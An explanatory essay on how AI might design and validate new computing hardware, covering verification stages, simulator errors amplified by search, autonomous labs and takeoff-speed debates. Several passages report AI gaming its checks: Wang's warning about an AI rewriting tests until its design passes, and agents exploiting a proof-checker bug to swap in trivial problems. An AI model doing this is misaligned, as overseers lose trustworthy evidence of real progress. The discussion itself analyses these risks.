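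The proof assistant Lean could confirm that a set of equations implies a certain chip speed, but not that the equations accurately describe the manufactured chip. Engineers therefore check a new chip in stages, and the later stages are generally slower, more expensive and more realistic.

### One design, stage by stage

Suppose an AI proposes a digital chip that predicts which of a language model's weights are needed to compute the next token, and fetches only those from memory. The model has 10 gigabytes of weights, and the memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second. A conventional chip that reads every weight for every token takes 10 milliseconds per token, so it produces 100 tokens a second for one user.

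An AI can use physical principles to check a design with almost no compute. Suppose a proposed chip skips half of a model's weights and takes 5 milliseconds to read the rest for each token. It can't exceed 200 tokens a second, so a proposal that promises 500 must contain a mistake. In Sankaralingam's idea factory, AI reviewers would filter thousands of designs in minutes this way. But the calculation gives only an upper limit on speed, because it omits any overhead that nobody anticipated.

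An analytical model uses equations to account for more of those delays. If correcting wrong predictions takes 1 millisecond per token, the chip produces 167 tokens a second. Sankaralingam reports that AI can build such a model from a research paper in under 20 minutes, while a person takes weeks or months. LIMINAL, a model of this kind that he helped develop, has an average error of about 14%, which is small enough to take a predicted gain of 67% seriously. However, it reached this accuracy only after its developers added delays typical of real systems, such as 4 microseconds to start each kernel.

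A cycle-accurate simulator models the chip one clock tick at a time. It might show that several cores often request data from the same part of the memory and have to queue, which adds another 1.5 milliseconds and cuts the speed to 133 tokens a second. AI has made these simulators much quicker to write. In Sankaralingam's tests, Claude added each of nine published techniques to an existing simulator in 10 to 20 minutes. But the simulators still run slowly. At 100,000 ticks a second, simulating one second of a 1 GHz chip's work takes almost three hours. Most also ignore electrical problems such as dips in voltage.

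The chip has to give correct answers as well as fast ones. Engineers often check this by running the same program on the new circuits and on a trusted reference, then comparing the results. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that did this for a processor it designed in 12 hours. A mismatch led the agent to a fault that let the processor carry out an instruction it should have discarded after a jump. The finished layout was for an academic model of a 7-nanometer process that no factory runs, so the processor would need a new layout before manufacture.

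Tests like these cover only the cases someone runs. Formal verification uses logic to prove that a property holds in every case, for example that the chip never uses a weight from the wrong layer of the model. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, distinguishes a full proof from a bounded check, which shows only that nothing goes wrong within a set number of steps. Even a full proof doesn't help if the engineers specified the wrong requirement, and a proof about a circuit's logic doesn't cover its heat or power use. Verification, including simulation and formal proofs, takes about half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chips and FPGAs.

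An FPGA prototype runs the design on real hardware. At 250 MHz, the speed of Redwood's prototype, it does one second of a 1 GHz chip's work in four seconds instead of three hours, so it can run whole AI models and reveal faults that appear only after billions of ticks. A capable board typically costs thousands of dollars, and preparing a large design for it takes hours. The prototype can't measure the final chip's speed or power use, because an FPGA implements the same logic with different circuits.

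The large costs begin at tape-out. A factory needs a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto silicon. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts the cost of a set at over $1 million for a 28-nanometer process, over $10 million at 7 nanometers, and up to about $40 million at 3 nanometers. Wang cites 2021 industry figures showing that processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Sankaralingam gives 3 to 4 months for a tape-out cycle at 12 nanometers and 6 to 9 months at 3 nanometers. According to Krishna and colleagues, bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million in total and takes 18 to 36 months.

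Engineers can finally measure the electrical effects once the chip is manufactured. For example, the voltage might dip whenever all the cores start at once, forcing them to slow the chip to 125 tokens a second. Some problems appear only in use. Customers might run models whose weights are harder to predict, or parts of the chip might wear out early. These measurements are the most realistic, but they take months or years and come too late to change the chip being tested.

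### How often the first chip works

Even after all these checks, engineers rarely get a chip right the first time. Siemens EDA reports that only 5% of respondents on chip projects had first-silicon success in 2026, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough to go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022. But Siemens EDA recruited its respondents differently from 2024 onwards, so only the 2024 and 2026 figures are directly comparable. All the figures are self-reported, and Siemens sells verification tools.

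Engineers can often still run software on a first version that fails this test and measure its speed, which may be all an AI needs to find out whether an idea is sound. Selling the chip, however, may require fixing the design and manufacturing it again. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* says a new set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and each remanufacture adds months.

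AI hasn't yet reversed the decline. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants report using AI for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that the hardest failures now come from interactions between parts. A product can still fail when firmware, power management and real workloads interact, even if each circuit passes its proofs and the software starts up on an emulator.

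Wang points out that preventing a remanufacture may save more time than speeding up any single stage. For example, if an extra month of checking cuts the chance of a six-month delay from 50% to 25%, it avoids a month and a half of delay on average, for a net gain of two weeks. An AI that produced designs faster but checked them less carefully could easily lose time overall.

### Why a new device has no trusted simulator

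For digital silicon, the early stages are a good guide to whether an idea is worth pursuing, though a complete product can still fail in many ways. *Chipstitch* (2025), a proposal for cheaper test chips, notes that many funders of chip research insist on manufactured silicon even though the results don't differ significantly from those of detailed simulations. Sankaralingam thinks even an FPGA prototype is often unnecessary for digital logic.

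Chip simulations are accurate because engineers have measured so many transistors. Before a factory offers a new manufacturing process, its engineers make test chips, measure the transistors at different voltages and temperatures, and fit equations to the results. Design software then combines these equations to predict how a chip with billions of transistors will behave. It can do this for a new digital chip because the chip is a new arrangement of parts whose behavior is already known.

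Suppose the AI invents an optical switch based on a material that nobody has used in a computer. It can write a simulator in an afternoon, but the simulator needs numbers for how much energy the switch uses, how much individual switches differ and how they age. Theory may supply some of these, but somebody has to build switches and measure them to get the rest. Estimates can be far off, as they were for some of IBM's cryotrons, which turned out to be much slower than expected.

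Testing a few switches can't establish that a computer built from them would work, because a computer needs very many switches that all work. If a chip has a million switches and no spares, an even chance that all of them work requires a failure rate of at most about 0.7 in a million per switch. If engineers test n switches and none fails, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To be that confident that the rate is low enough for this chip, they would have to test over four million switches without a failure.

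That is easier than it sounds, because one test chip can hold millions of switches, and designers can add spares or correct errors. But someone first has to learn how to make millions of switches on one chip, which has taken far longer with nanotubes than making the first transistor did.

Some new hardware relies on physics that simulators already model well. Light in glass and silicon follows well-understood equations, so simulators can accurately predict the behavior of many optical parts, as they did for Princeton's radio chips. An optical computer that used only such parts would need new measurements mainly for manufacturing errors, heat, and the conversion between light and electric signals, while a computer based on a new physical effect would need them for almost everything.

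### How a search exploits a simulator's errors

An inaccurate simulator does more harm in a large search than in a single test. Suppose an AI generates 10,000 chip designs, of which 10 are 1.3 times as good as a GPU and the rest are no better than one. The simulator's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a design that equals a GPU usually scores between 0.8 and 1.2.

Among 9,990 ordinary designs, a few will score very high by chance. The highest score among them will be about 1.77 on average, while the highest among the ten good designs will be about 1.61. The AI will therefore probably choose an ordinary design and expect it to be 77% better than a GPU.

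| Typical simulator error | Best score of an ordinary design | Best score of a good design | Chance that the top design is a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.77 | 1.61 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.45 | 85% |

Halving the error makes the search far more reliable, but the winner is still overrated. A design that is really 1.3 times as good wins with a score of about 1.45. Testing more than one design on real hardware also helps. Even with the larger error, the 100 highest-scoring designs would include at least one good one about 90% of the time, but someone would have to build all 100 to find it. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) puts a 28-nanometer mask set at $2–3 million, so the masks alone would cost at least $200 million if each design were made separately.

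Sankaralingam's funnel deals with random errors by rescoring the survivors at each stage with a different method, since a design is unlikely to score well by luck five times. This works less well if several methods share the same mistake. If every simulator underestimates the energy needed to turn light into electric signals, designs that constantly make this conversion will do well at every stage. A stronger search would make the problem worse, because it would find the designs that benefit most from the mistake.

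Wang warns that an AI that can change its own tests may keep repairing a test until its design passes. Wang argues that changing a test, even a faulty one, should count as a change to the requirements and need separate approval. Using several AI reviewers may not help much, since they may have learned the same misconceptions from the same training data.

### Feedback from chips in use

Sankaralingam accepts that simulation is never perfect and that a search may therefore optimize the wrong thing. His main reply is that engineers would record how each chip performs for customers, compare this with the simulation's predictions and correct its models. They could start with the chips already in data centers, before the AI had designed any of its own.

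He also suggests conservative targets. If the AI aims for a chip twice as good as the current one and the result is only 1.5 times as good, the project still succeeds. The models should give a range with each estimate, such as 2.3 times plus or minus 0.3, so that the search doesn't favor designs with high but unreliable scores. He recommends adding only one feature per generation that might fail in unfamiliar ways, and making a small batch first.

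These are good answers for digital chips, where each generation resembles the last. Sankaralingam admits that the first generation of AI-designed chips would lack feedback, so predictions about it would be less accurate. If those chips disappointed, the company might give up before a second generation could show the benefit of the feedback.

An optical computer would have this problem for much longer. Few customers would use it until it nearly matched a GPU, so its designers would get little feedback before then. They also couldn't add one new feature at a time, because nearly everything in the first machine would be new. A conservative target would offer little protection, because even a successful prototype would be far worse than a GPU. Selling optical parts for data links could provide some of the missing measurements.

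### DeepMind's evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues call a broader version of this difficulty the Evaluation Problem. Self-improvement needs a way to tell whether each new AI is better than the last, and this evaluation has to keep pace with the AI's improvement. Existing benchmarks quickly become too easy. Once AI is better than people at everything being tested, people can no longer judge its answers by comparing them with their own. Without good evaluation, self-improvement could stall, or the AI could get better at passing tests and worse at what the tests were supposed to measure.

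Even in mathematics, an AI can sometimes cheat the system that checks its work. Researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to others. Some agents pointed out the cheating and eventually staged a boycott. The fault was in the checker's software, not in the idea of checking proofs, and people can fix such a bug for good. A simulator of a new device, however, can be wrong about the physics even if its code has no bugs.

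Genewein and colleagues write about measuring general intelligence, but chips are often easier to evaluate. If an optical computer runs the same model as a GPU and gives the same answers, engineers only have to compare speed, energy use and cost. Evaluation is harder if the new hardware suits a different kind of AI. A neuromorphic chip might run a different type of network very efficiently, but someone would still have to show that the network is as capable as a transformer.

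One proposal is to have AI create new tests automatically. Another is to give it open-ended goals, such as making scientific progress, which are harder to cheat but give slow and noisy feedback. An "Embodied Bottleneck" would apply if further progress required AI to discover new concepts from the physical world. An AI could propose a new physical law very quickly, but confirming it would take as long as the experiments do. This delay would limit hardware self-improvement in particular.

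### What autonomous laboratories have shown

Robots can take over some of those experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, robots make and measure samples while software selects the next experiment. *Exploring self-driving labs for optoelectronic materials* (2026) describes the usual method. The software fits a statistical model to the measurements so far, then uses it to predict the result of each untried recipe and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The robots make and measure the sample expected to be most informative, and the software updates the model with the result.

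This partly makes up for the lack of a trusted simulator, because the laboratory builds one as it goes and estimates its errors. But the estimates are reliable only for recipes similar to those already tried.

The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described its first long run. The original abstract (reproduced in the literature database QxMD) claimed 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and the laboratory identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

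Critics questioned whether the compounds had been identified correctly and whether they were new. Different compounds can scatter X-rays in similar ways, so software may match a pattern to the wrong compound. In 2026, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged the concerns in *Author Correction*. According to Briefly's *Author correction*, a summary of that notice, a manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. According to the correction, "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, a much weaker claim than new to science. The paper's title now uses "inorganic" instead of "novel".

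So the A-Lab's robots did better than its critics might have expected, but the interpretation and the claim of novelty were weak. Novelty has also been a problem elsewhere. According to the title of a paper by Juelsholt and colleagues, cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures, "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

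More recent laboratories give AI a larger role. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes language-model agents working with robots to make lithium halide spinels, a family of solids that conduct lithium ions and react with air. The work covered materials involving 19 metals, which is good evidence that an AI-run laboratory can explore a wide range of chemistry within a family that people have chosen.

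*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that computers now predict materials orders of magnitude faster than laboratories can make them, and that automated laboratories haven't yet considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. One reason is that published recipes often leave out details that matter, or that nobody knows.

Physical trials can also mislead an AI. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a laboratory can't detect a failure that its instruments don't measure. If it measures a film's conductivity only on the first day, it could choose one that falls apart in a month. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, describe the same danger for robots, whose training can reinforce a mistake that their sensors missed. They add that equipment worn or broken in a failed trial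 can't be restored to a saved version the way software can.

To turn a powder into a computer, manufacturers also have to form the material into thin, even films, cut patterns in them, attach contacts and get millions of devices to behave alike. *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction* (2026) is closer to this, since it concerns growing crystalline films in atomic layers while software monitors how they scatter electrons. A laboratory that could make a film, build a switch from it, measure the switch and use the result to design the next one would be much more useful to an AI looking for new hardware.

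### What an AI would need to do this alone

To search for new hardware and validate it without people, an AI would need a measurable goal, a simulator whose errors are known, cheap physical trials, access to fabrication, and authority to spend money. The first four depend on the kind of hardware.

| Hardware | Measurable goal | Simulator with known errors | Cheap physical trials | Access to fabrication |
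|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital design on an FPGA | Yes | Yes, for the logic | Yes | Not needed |
| Manufactured digital chip | Yes | Mostly | No | Through commercial factories |
| Optical chip made from known parts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Through some factories |
| Transistors made from a new material | For single devices | No | In some laboratories | On a few specialized lines |
| Computer based on a new physical effect | Only once it can run AI | No | Rarely | Usually none |

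FPGAs already come close to meeting every condition. An AI can write a design, load it onto a board, measure it and try again within days, and a mistake costs very little. But an FPGA can test only digital logic, so this loop could validate new architectures but not a new kind of switch.

Cheaper trials would help most with manufactured chips. Factories already let several customers share a wafer, which spreads the cost of the masks, but they set a minimum area. *Chipstitch* gives the example of a cryptographic circuit that needs only 0.076 square millimeters. Buying the minimum area would cost more than ten times as much as buying only the area the circuit needs. The paper proposes fitting hundreds of small designs onto a single die to share the cost. An AI could then test the 100 best candidates from a search without buying 100 mask sets, if each idea fits in a small circuit. It would still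 have to wait months for the results.

For new materials, the biggest problem is the lack of an adequate simulator, and only measurements can fix that. A self-driving laboratory could make many of these measurements, but each laboratory handles a narrow range of materials and processes. To compare nanotubes, superconductors and optical switches, an AI would need several laboratories, or would have to send instructions to people who run them.

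Access to fabrication depends partly on the choice of process. Leading factories give priority to their largest customers, but Sankaralingam notes that older processes, such as 12-nanometer ones, have plenty of capacity. A design that uses a new material is harder to get made, because a factory may refuse to let the material near equipment it could contaminate.

Companies could already give an AI authority to spend money, but they have good reasons to limit it. Sankaralingam wants people to keep control of major decisions, such as whether to tape out a chip. A company might let an AI spend a few thousand dollars on FPGA boards without asking, and perhaps more on shared wafers once its predictions had proved accurate. Spending on early work on a new physical effect would be the hardest to delegate, because the AI would have no record of accurate predictions about that effect.

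## What would happen once a new paradigm reached parity?

In the toy model, the AI improves faster once the optical computer matches the GPU, but it doesn't suddenly leap ahead. If GPUs double in performance every two years and optical computers every year, the optical computer is only 1.4 times as good as the GPU one year after parity, and twice as good after two.

That result depends on the optical computer continuing to improve at the same steady rate. A new paradigm might instead far surpass the old one within months, or become slightly better and then stop improving.

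### Byrnes's case for a jump

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a jump, though from a new kind of software rather than new hardware. He thinks language models will never be able to found and run a large company on their own, and that AI that can will use a learning algorithm closer to the human brain's. This algorithm would seem irrelevant until very late. It would then take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, to reach superintelligence. He uses that term for AI that is much better than people at figuring things out in almost every field. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

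Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in the genome. People with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that researchers would have little left to do once they found it.

Byrnes expects the new AI to look useless at first because of how it would learn. Language models gain abilities quickly by imitating human text, but it's unclear how to get them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and making it far better than any human took little more. He thinks any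 obstacle to superintelligence would already have stopped a brain-like AI from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do those things, developers could run it faster, give it more artificial neurons, or make many copies and merge what the copies learned.

On Byrnes's account, this jump wouldn't need recursive self-improvement or new hardware. The AI would become an excellent AI researcher only near the end of the two years, so its own research would just shorten an already short period. Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming GPU would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch.

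### Replies to Byrnes

Byrnes argued that such a powerful algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet. He pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that a hard problem can have a simple solution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Anthropic used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which is still hardly simple, although formal proofs tend to be much longer than ordinary ones.

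The proof supports Byrnes's point that a problem can resist great effort for a long time and then be solved. But it counts against his prediction that language models would remain research tools in the same category as Google or PyTorch. If a language model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, it might also help find a new learning algorithm. Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if it did, because he is mainly concerned about what happens afterwards. But it matters a great deal for compounding, because the old paradigm's gains would then have helped produce the new one.

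One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that several rivals to the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, have matched it without substantially surpassing it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck might lie in the overall approach. These rivals are all neural networks that learn from human text, so they are weak evidence about a brain-like algorithm. They do show that a new design can reach parity and then fail to pull ahead.

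Another commenter saw no reason to expect a better paradigm within five or ten years, because neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. Someone replied that experiments were getting cheaper. They roughly estimated that the computation a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers can therefore now try many ideas at a scale that few could afford before.

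The hardest question for Byrnes is why the easy improvements would come only after AI reaches human level. Developers could also run a mediocre brain-like AI faster and in more copies, so it would become useful earlier and replace language models more gradually. He replies that a gradual replacement requires some ingredient that is slow to improve, and that he can't see what it would be. This is weak evidence that no such ingredient exists, because nobody has found the algorithm yet and we may not be able to foresee its bottlenecks.

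His argument also applies poorly to the optical computer. AlphaZero passed human players easily because nothing about the human level made further progress harder. Matching the GPU may not make further progress harder either, but there is no obvious reason why an optical computer that took 20 years to get there would then improve faster.

### Christiano's case for continuity

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect gradual change. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so if many people are trying, somebody will probably make the worse version first, and if it is almost as good, people will use it. Transformative AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

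*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's forecast of AI takeoff in terms of the world economy, which doubles about every 25 years. He expected the economy to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Growth would therefore average about 19% a year for a period before it reached 100% in any single year.

Christiano's argument suggests that customers would be using the optical computer for some jobs well before it beat the GPU overall. By the time it did, it would already have software, suppliers and a production line. It would be better than the GPU at some jobs and worse at others, so nobody could name the exact date of parity.

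The argument is weaker where a technology slightly worse than the existing one is worthless. Few people would buy a computer that did 80% of a GPU's work at the same price and had no other advantage. Sales could then jump when the technology got close to parity, even though it had improved smoothly for years. The AI's usable capability still wouldn't jump, because the first optical computer worth switching to would be only slightly better than the GPU it replaced.

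Continuous progress can still be fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

### How often have technologies jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. A jump counted as moderate at 10 years and large at 100, and as robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

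Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of 10 years or more. Twelve of the 38, or 32%, had a large and robust one. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that caused all the large, robust jumps. By a rough count, five came from a fundamentally different technology overtaking an old one: the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles and a new class of superconductors. A second telegraph cable repeated the first one's jump because the first had failed after about a month. The others included a giant ship, a long bridge and a long-range gun.

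New paradigms caused about half of the biggest jumps, but we can't infer from this how often a new paradigm causes one. Some new paradigms in the same study took over without any jump of 10 years or more.

| New technology | What it overtook | Measure | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph cable | Ships | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | About 2,100 years |
| Airplane | Ocean liners | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | About 350 years |
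| Nuclear weapons | Chemical explosives | Energy for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
| Optical fiber | Copper cable | Total bandwidth across the Atlantic | Under 10 years |
| AlexNet, a neural network | Earlier image-recognition software | Share of images labeled wrongly | Under 10 years |

Optical fiber is the closest precedent for the optical computer, since it also uses light to do a job that electric currents used to do. But a gain of "under 10 years" of progress can still be large when the old technology is improving quickly. If GPUs double in performance every two years, 10 years of progress is a factor of 32, so an optical computer that suddenly did 20 times as much as a GPU wouldn't count as a jump in this study, although it would matter a great deal to an AI running on it.

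The airplane shows how steady progress can produce a jump. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane could already fly at about the speed of the fastest ocean liners, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Planes got faster for the next 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. By the time one could make the trip non-stop, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

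An optical computer could do the same if one missing part kept it from running large models. Its arithmetic might become 50 times better than a GPU's while its memory was still too small, and the whole gain would become useful once the memory was ready. People tracking the parts could predict this. Grace notes that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles, because a missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic.

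In other cases, a new technology mainly changed the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before the new class of superconductors appeared, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. This is closer to what happens at parity in the toy model.

### New devices have to be manufactured

A new algorithm can run on existing chips as soon as someone finds it. Training a model with it takes time, but developers can then copy the model to every suitable chip they have. A new device adds little to the world's computing power until factories have made it in large numbers.

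If a data center is full with 100 old devices and each new device does ten times the work of an old one, replacing one old device raises total computing power from 100 to 99 + 10 = 109, or by 9%. Replacing 50 raises it to 50 + 500 = 550, or 5.5 times the original.

| Share of new devices | Total computing power |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 100% | 10 |

Suppose new devices, each ten times as powerful as an old one, replace the old ones one for one. If their share starts at 1% and doubles every year, it takes more than five and a half years to reach 50%, and total computing power doubles only about every 2.4 years on average over that time. An algorithm that made every old chip ten times as efficient would bring the full tenfold gain almost immediately.

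An AI company could benefit sooner by giving the first new devices to the AI that designs their successors. If this design work used only 1% of the hardware, the first 1% of new devices would multiply its computing power by ten while hardly affecting other uses. The self-improvement loop could therefore restart years before the new devices were common. This approach works best for running more copies of an existing model, because training a better one could take far more than 1% of the hardware.

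Factories may not always be so slow. Forethought points out that a population of fruit flies can double in days, and each new fly has a small brain. But it adds that a fly's brain can't run the variety of software a chip can, so it's unclear whether general-purpose computers could multiply as quickly.

A hardware jump would also be easier to see coming than an algorithmic one. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train the new AI once its algorithm is known, so a small team could train it with little warning. Making optical computers in large numbers would require factories, suppliers and customers.

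### A stall after parity

The new paradigm could also pass the old one and soon reach its own limits, as pyramids did. Earlier structures had taken thousands of years to grow from 5 meters to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, was 62.5 meters tall. The Egyptians reached 146.5 meters within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

If an optical computer could improve only a hundredfold beyond parity, faster progress would bring it to that limit sooner. At one doubling a year, it would take nearly seven years to get there. An AI that took a year for the first doubling, and half as long for each doubling as for the one before, would get there in less than two. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the related point that very rapid growth may last only a short time and still cover a huge range of capability. Progress might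 therefore stall early but leave the AI a hundred times better equipped to look for the next paradigm. Whether that would be enough depends on how much harder the next paradigm would be to find.

Until manufacturing sets a minimum time for each generation, progress could keep accelerating even if the new machines didn't double in speed every generation. Ord describes a result by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extended Solomonoff's model. If the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times and the fourth sixteen times, and design times shrink to match, the generations take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Any number of generations would take less than 20 months in total.

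Stalls probably last longer in hardware than in software. An AI that reaches the limits of one algorithm can start testing another on the same chips the next day. If it reaches the limits of optical hardware, it may need a new material, new manufacturing equipment and then years of production before the replacement makes up much of total computing capacity.

### How a software explosion could shorten the search

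The search for new hardware could go much faster if AI software had already improved a great deal. Forethought's three scenarios differ mainly in how much software improves first. Suppose a search would take human engineers 20 years of thinking followed by 5 years of building and testing.

| Scenario | Illustrative effect of AI | Thinking | Building and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Thinking goes twice as fast | 10 years | 5 years | 15 years |
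| Bumpy | Thinking goes 1,000 times as fast | 1 week | 5 years | 5 years |
| Rapid | Thinking goes a million times as fast, and physical work ten times as fast | 10 minutes | 6 months | 6 months |

In the bumpy and rapid rows, effective compute grows by factors of 1,000 and one million, and research speed is assumed to grow by the same factors. That is generous, because the AI would probably use much of the extra compute to run more copies, which would often duplicate each other's work. But the exact speedup hardly affects the total time. Even if thinking were only 20 times as fast in the bumpy scenario, the total would be six years instead of five.

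Most of the difference between the bumpy and rapid scenarios comes from building and testing. In the rapid scenario, this work speeds up before software progress noticeably slows, so the search for new hardware might cause no visible pause. In the bumpy scenario, software progress has already slowed, so the five years would be a visible pause.

The gradual scenario starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and has the longest search for a new device. But by the time the device was ready, AI and robots might be building factories quickly, so it would take less time to go from 1% to 50% of installed hardware.

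Forethought thinks acceleration is more likely when hardware is part of the loop. It estimates about a 65% chance that chip technology would accelerate on its own, about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% with chip production included. These rough estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The chip technology estimate also relies on past returns to hardware research, so it would be too high if finding a new paradigm takes much more work than improving an old one.

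### What current forecasts assume

The most prominent recent forecasts extend the trends in today's AI and allow no separate time for a change of paradigm. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

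Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with about 80% of the speedup due to AI. They take this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November.

Their simple models extend trends such as how well AI chooses research directions, how much it speeds up engineers and what share of research tasks it automates. Most give dates in the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028. Such a forecast would reflect the need for a new paradigm only after one of the trends had started to slow.

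The group's earlier model works similarly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to replace a company's human programmers. One way to set that amount uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, though they say it's unclear whether any finite length would be enough. If today's kind of AI could never replace those programmers, the model would give a date that was much too early.

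Recent experience favors extending the trends. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. In March 2025, Todd predicted that four drivers of progress, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But 18 months of progress without reaching a limit is only modest evidence about where the limit is.

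*New Paradigms Won't Save You* discusses how different a new paradigm would need to be from current AI. It treats AI methods as a family tree, running from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022. A successor that branched off after 2017 could keep most of what developers have learned about language models, so it would start only slightly behind them. A successor that shared only neural networks with language models would start much further behind.

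Some forecasters are more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that human-level AI was 5 to 25 years away, but had little confidence in the numbers. In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, he still expected the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different.

If forecasts that AI will be able to do the research itself in 2027 are right, new kinds of hardware will have contributed almost nothing to that advance. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took about 22 months from the start of design to first use, which is unusually fast. Even at that pace, an optical chip begun in December 2026 would not enter service until October 2028. The AI would therefore do most of the work of bringing the optical computer to parity.
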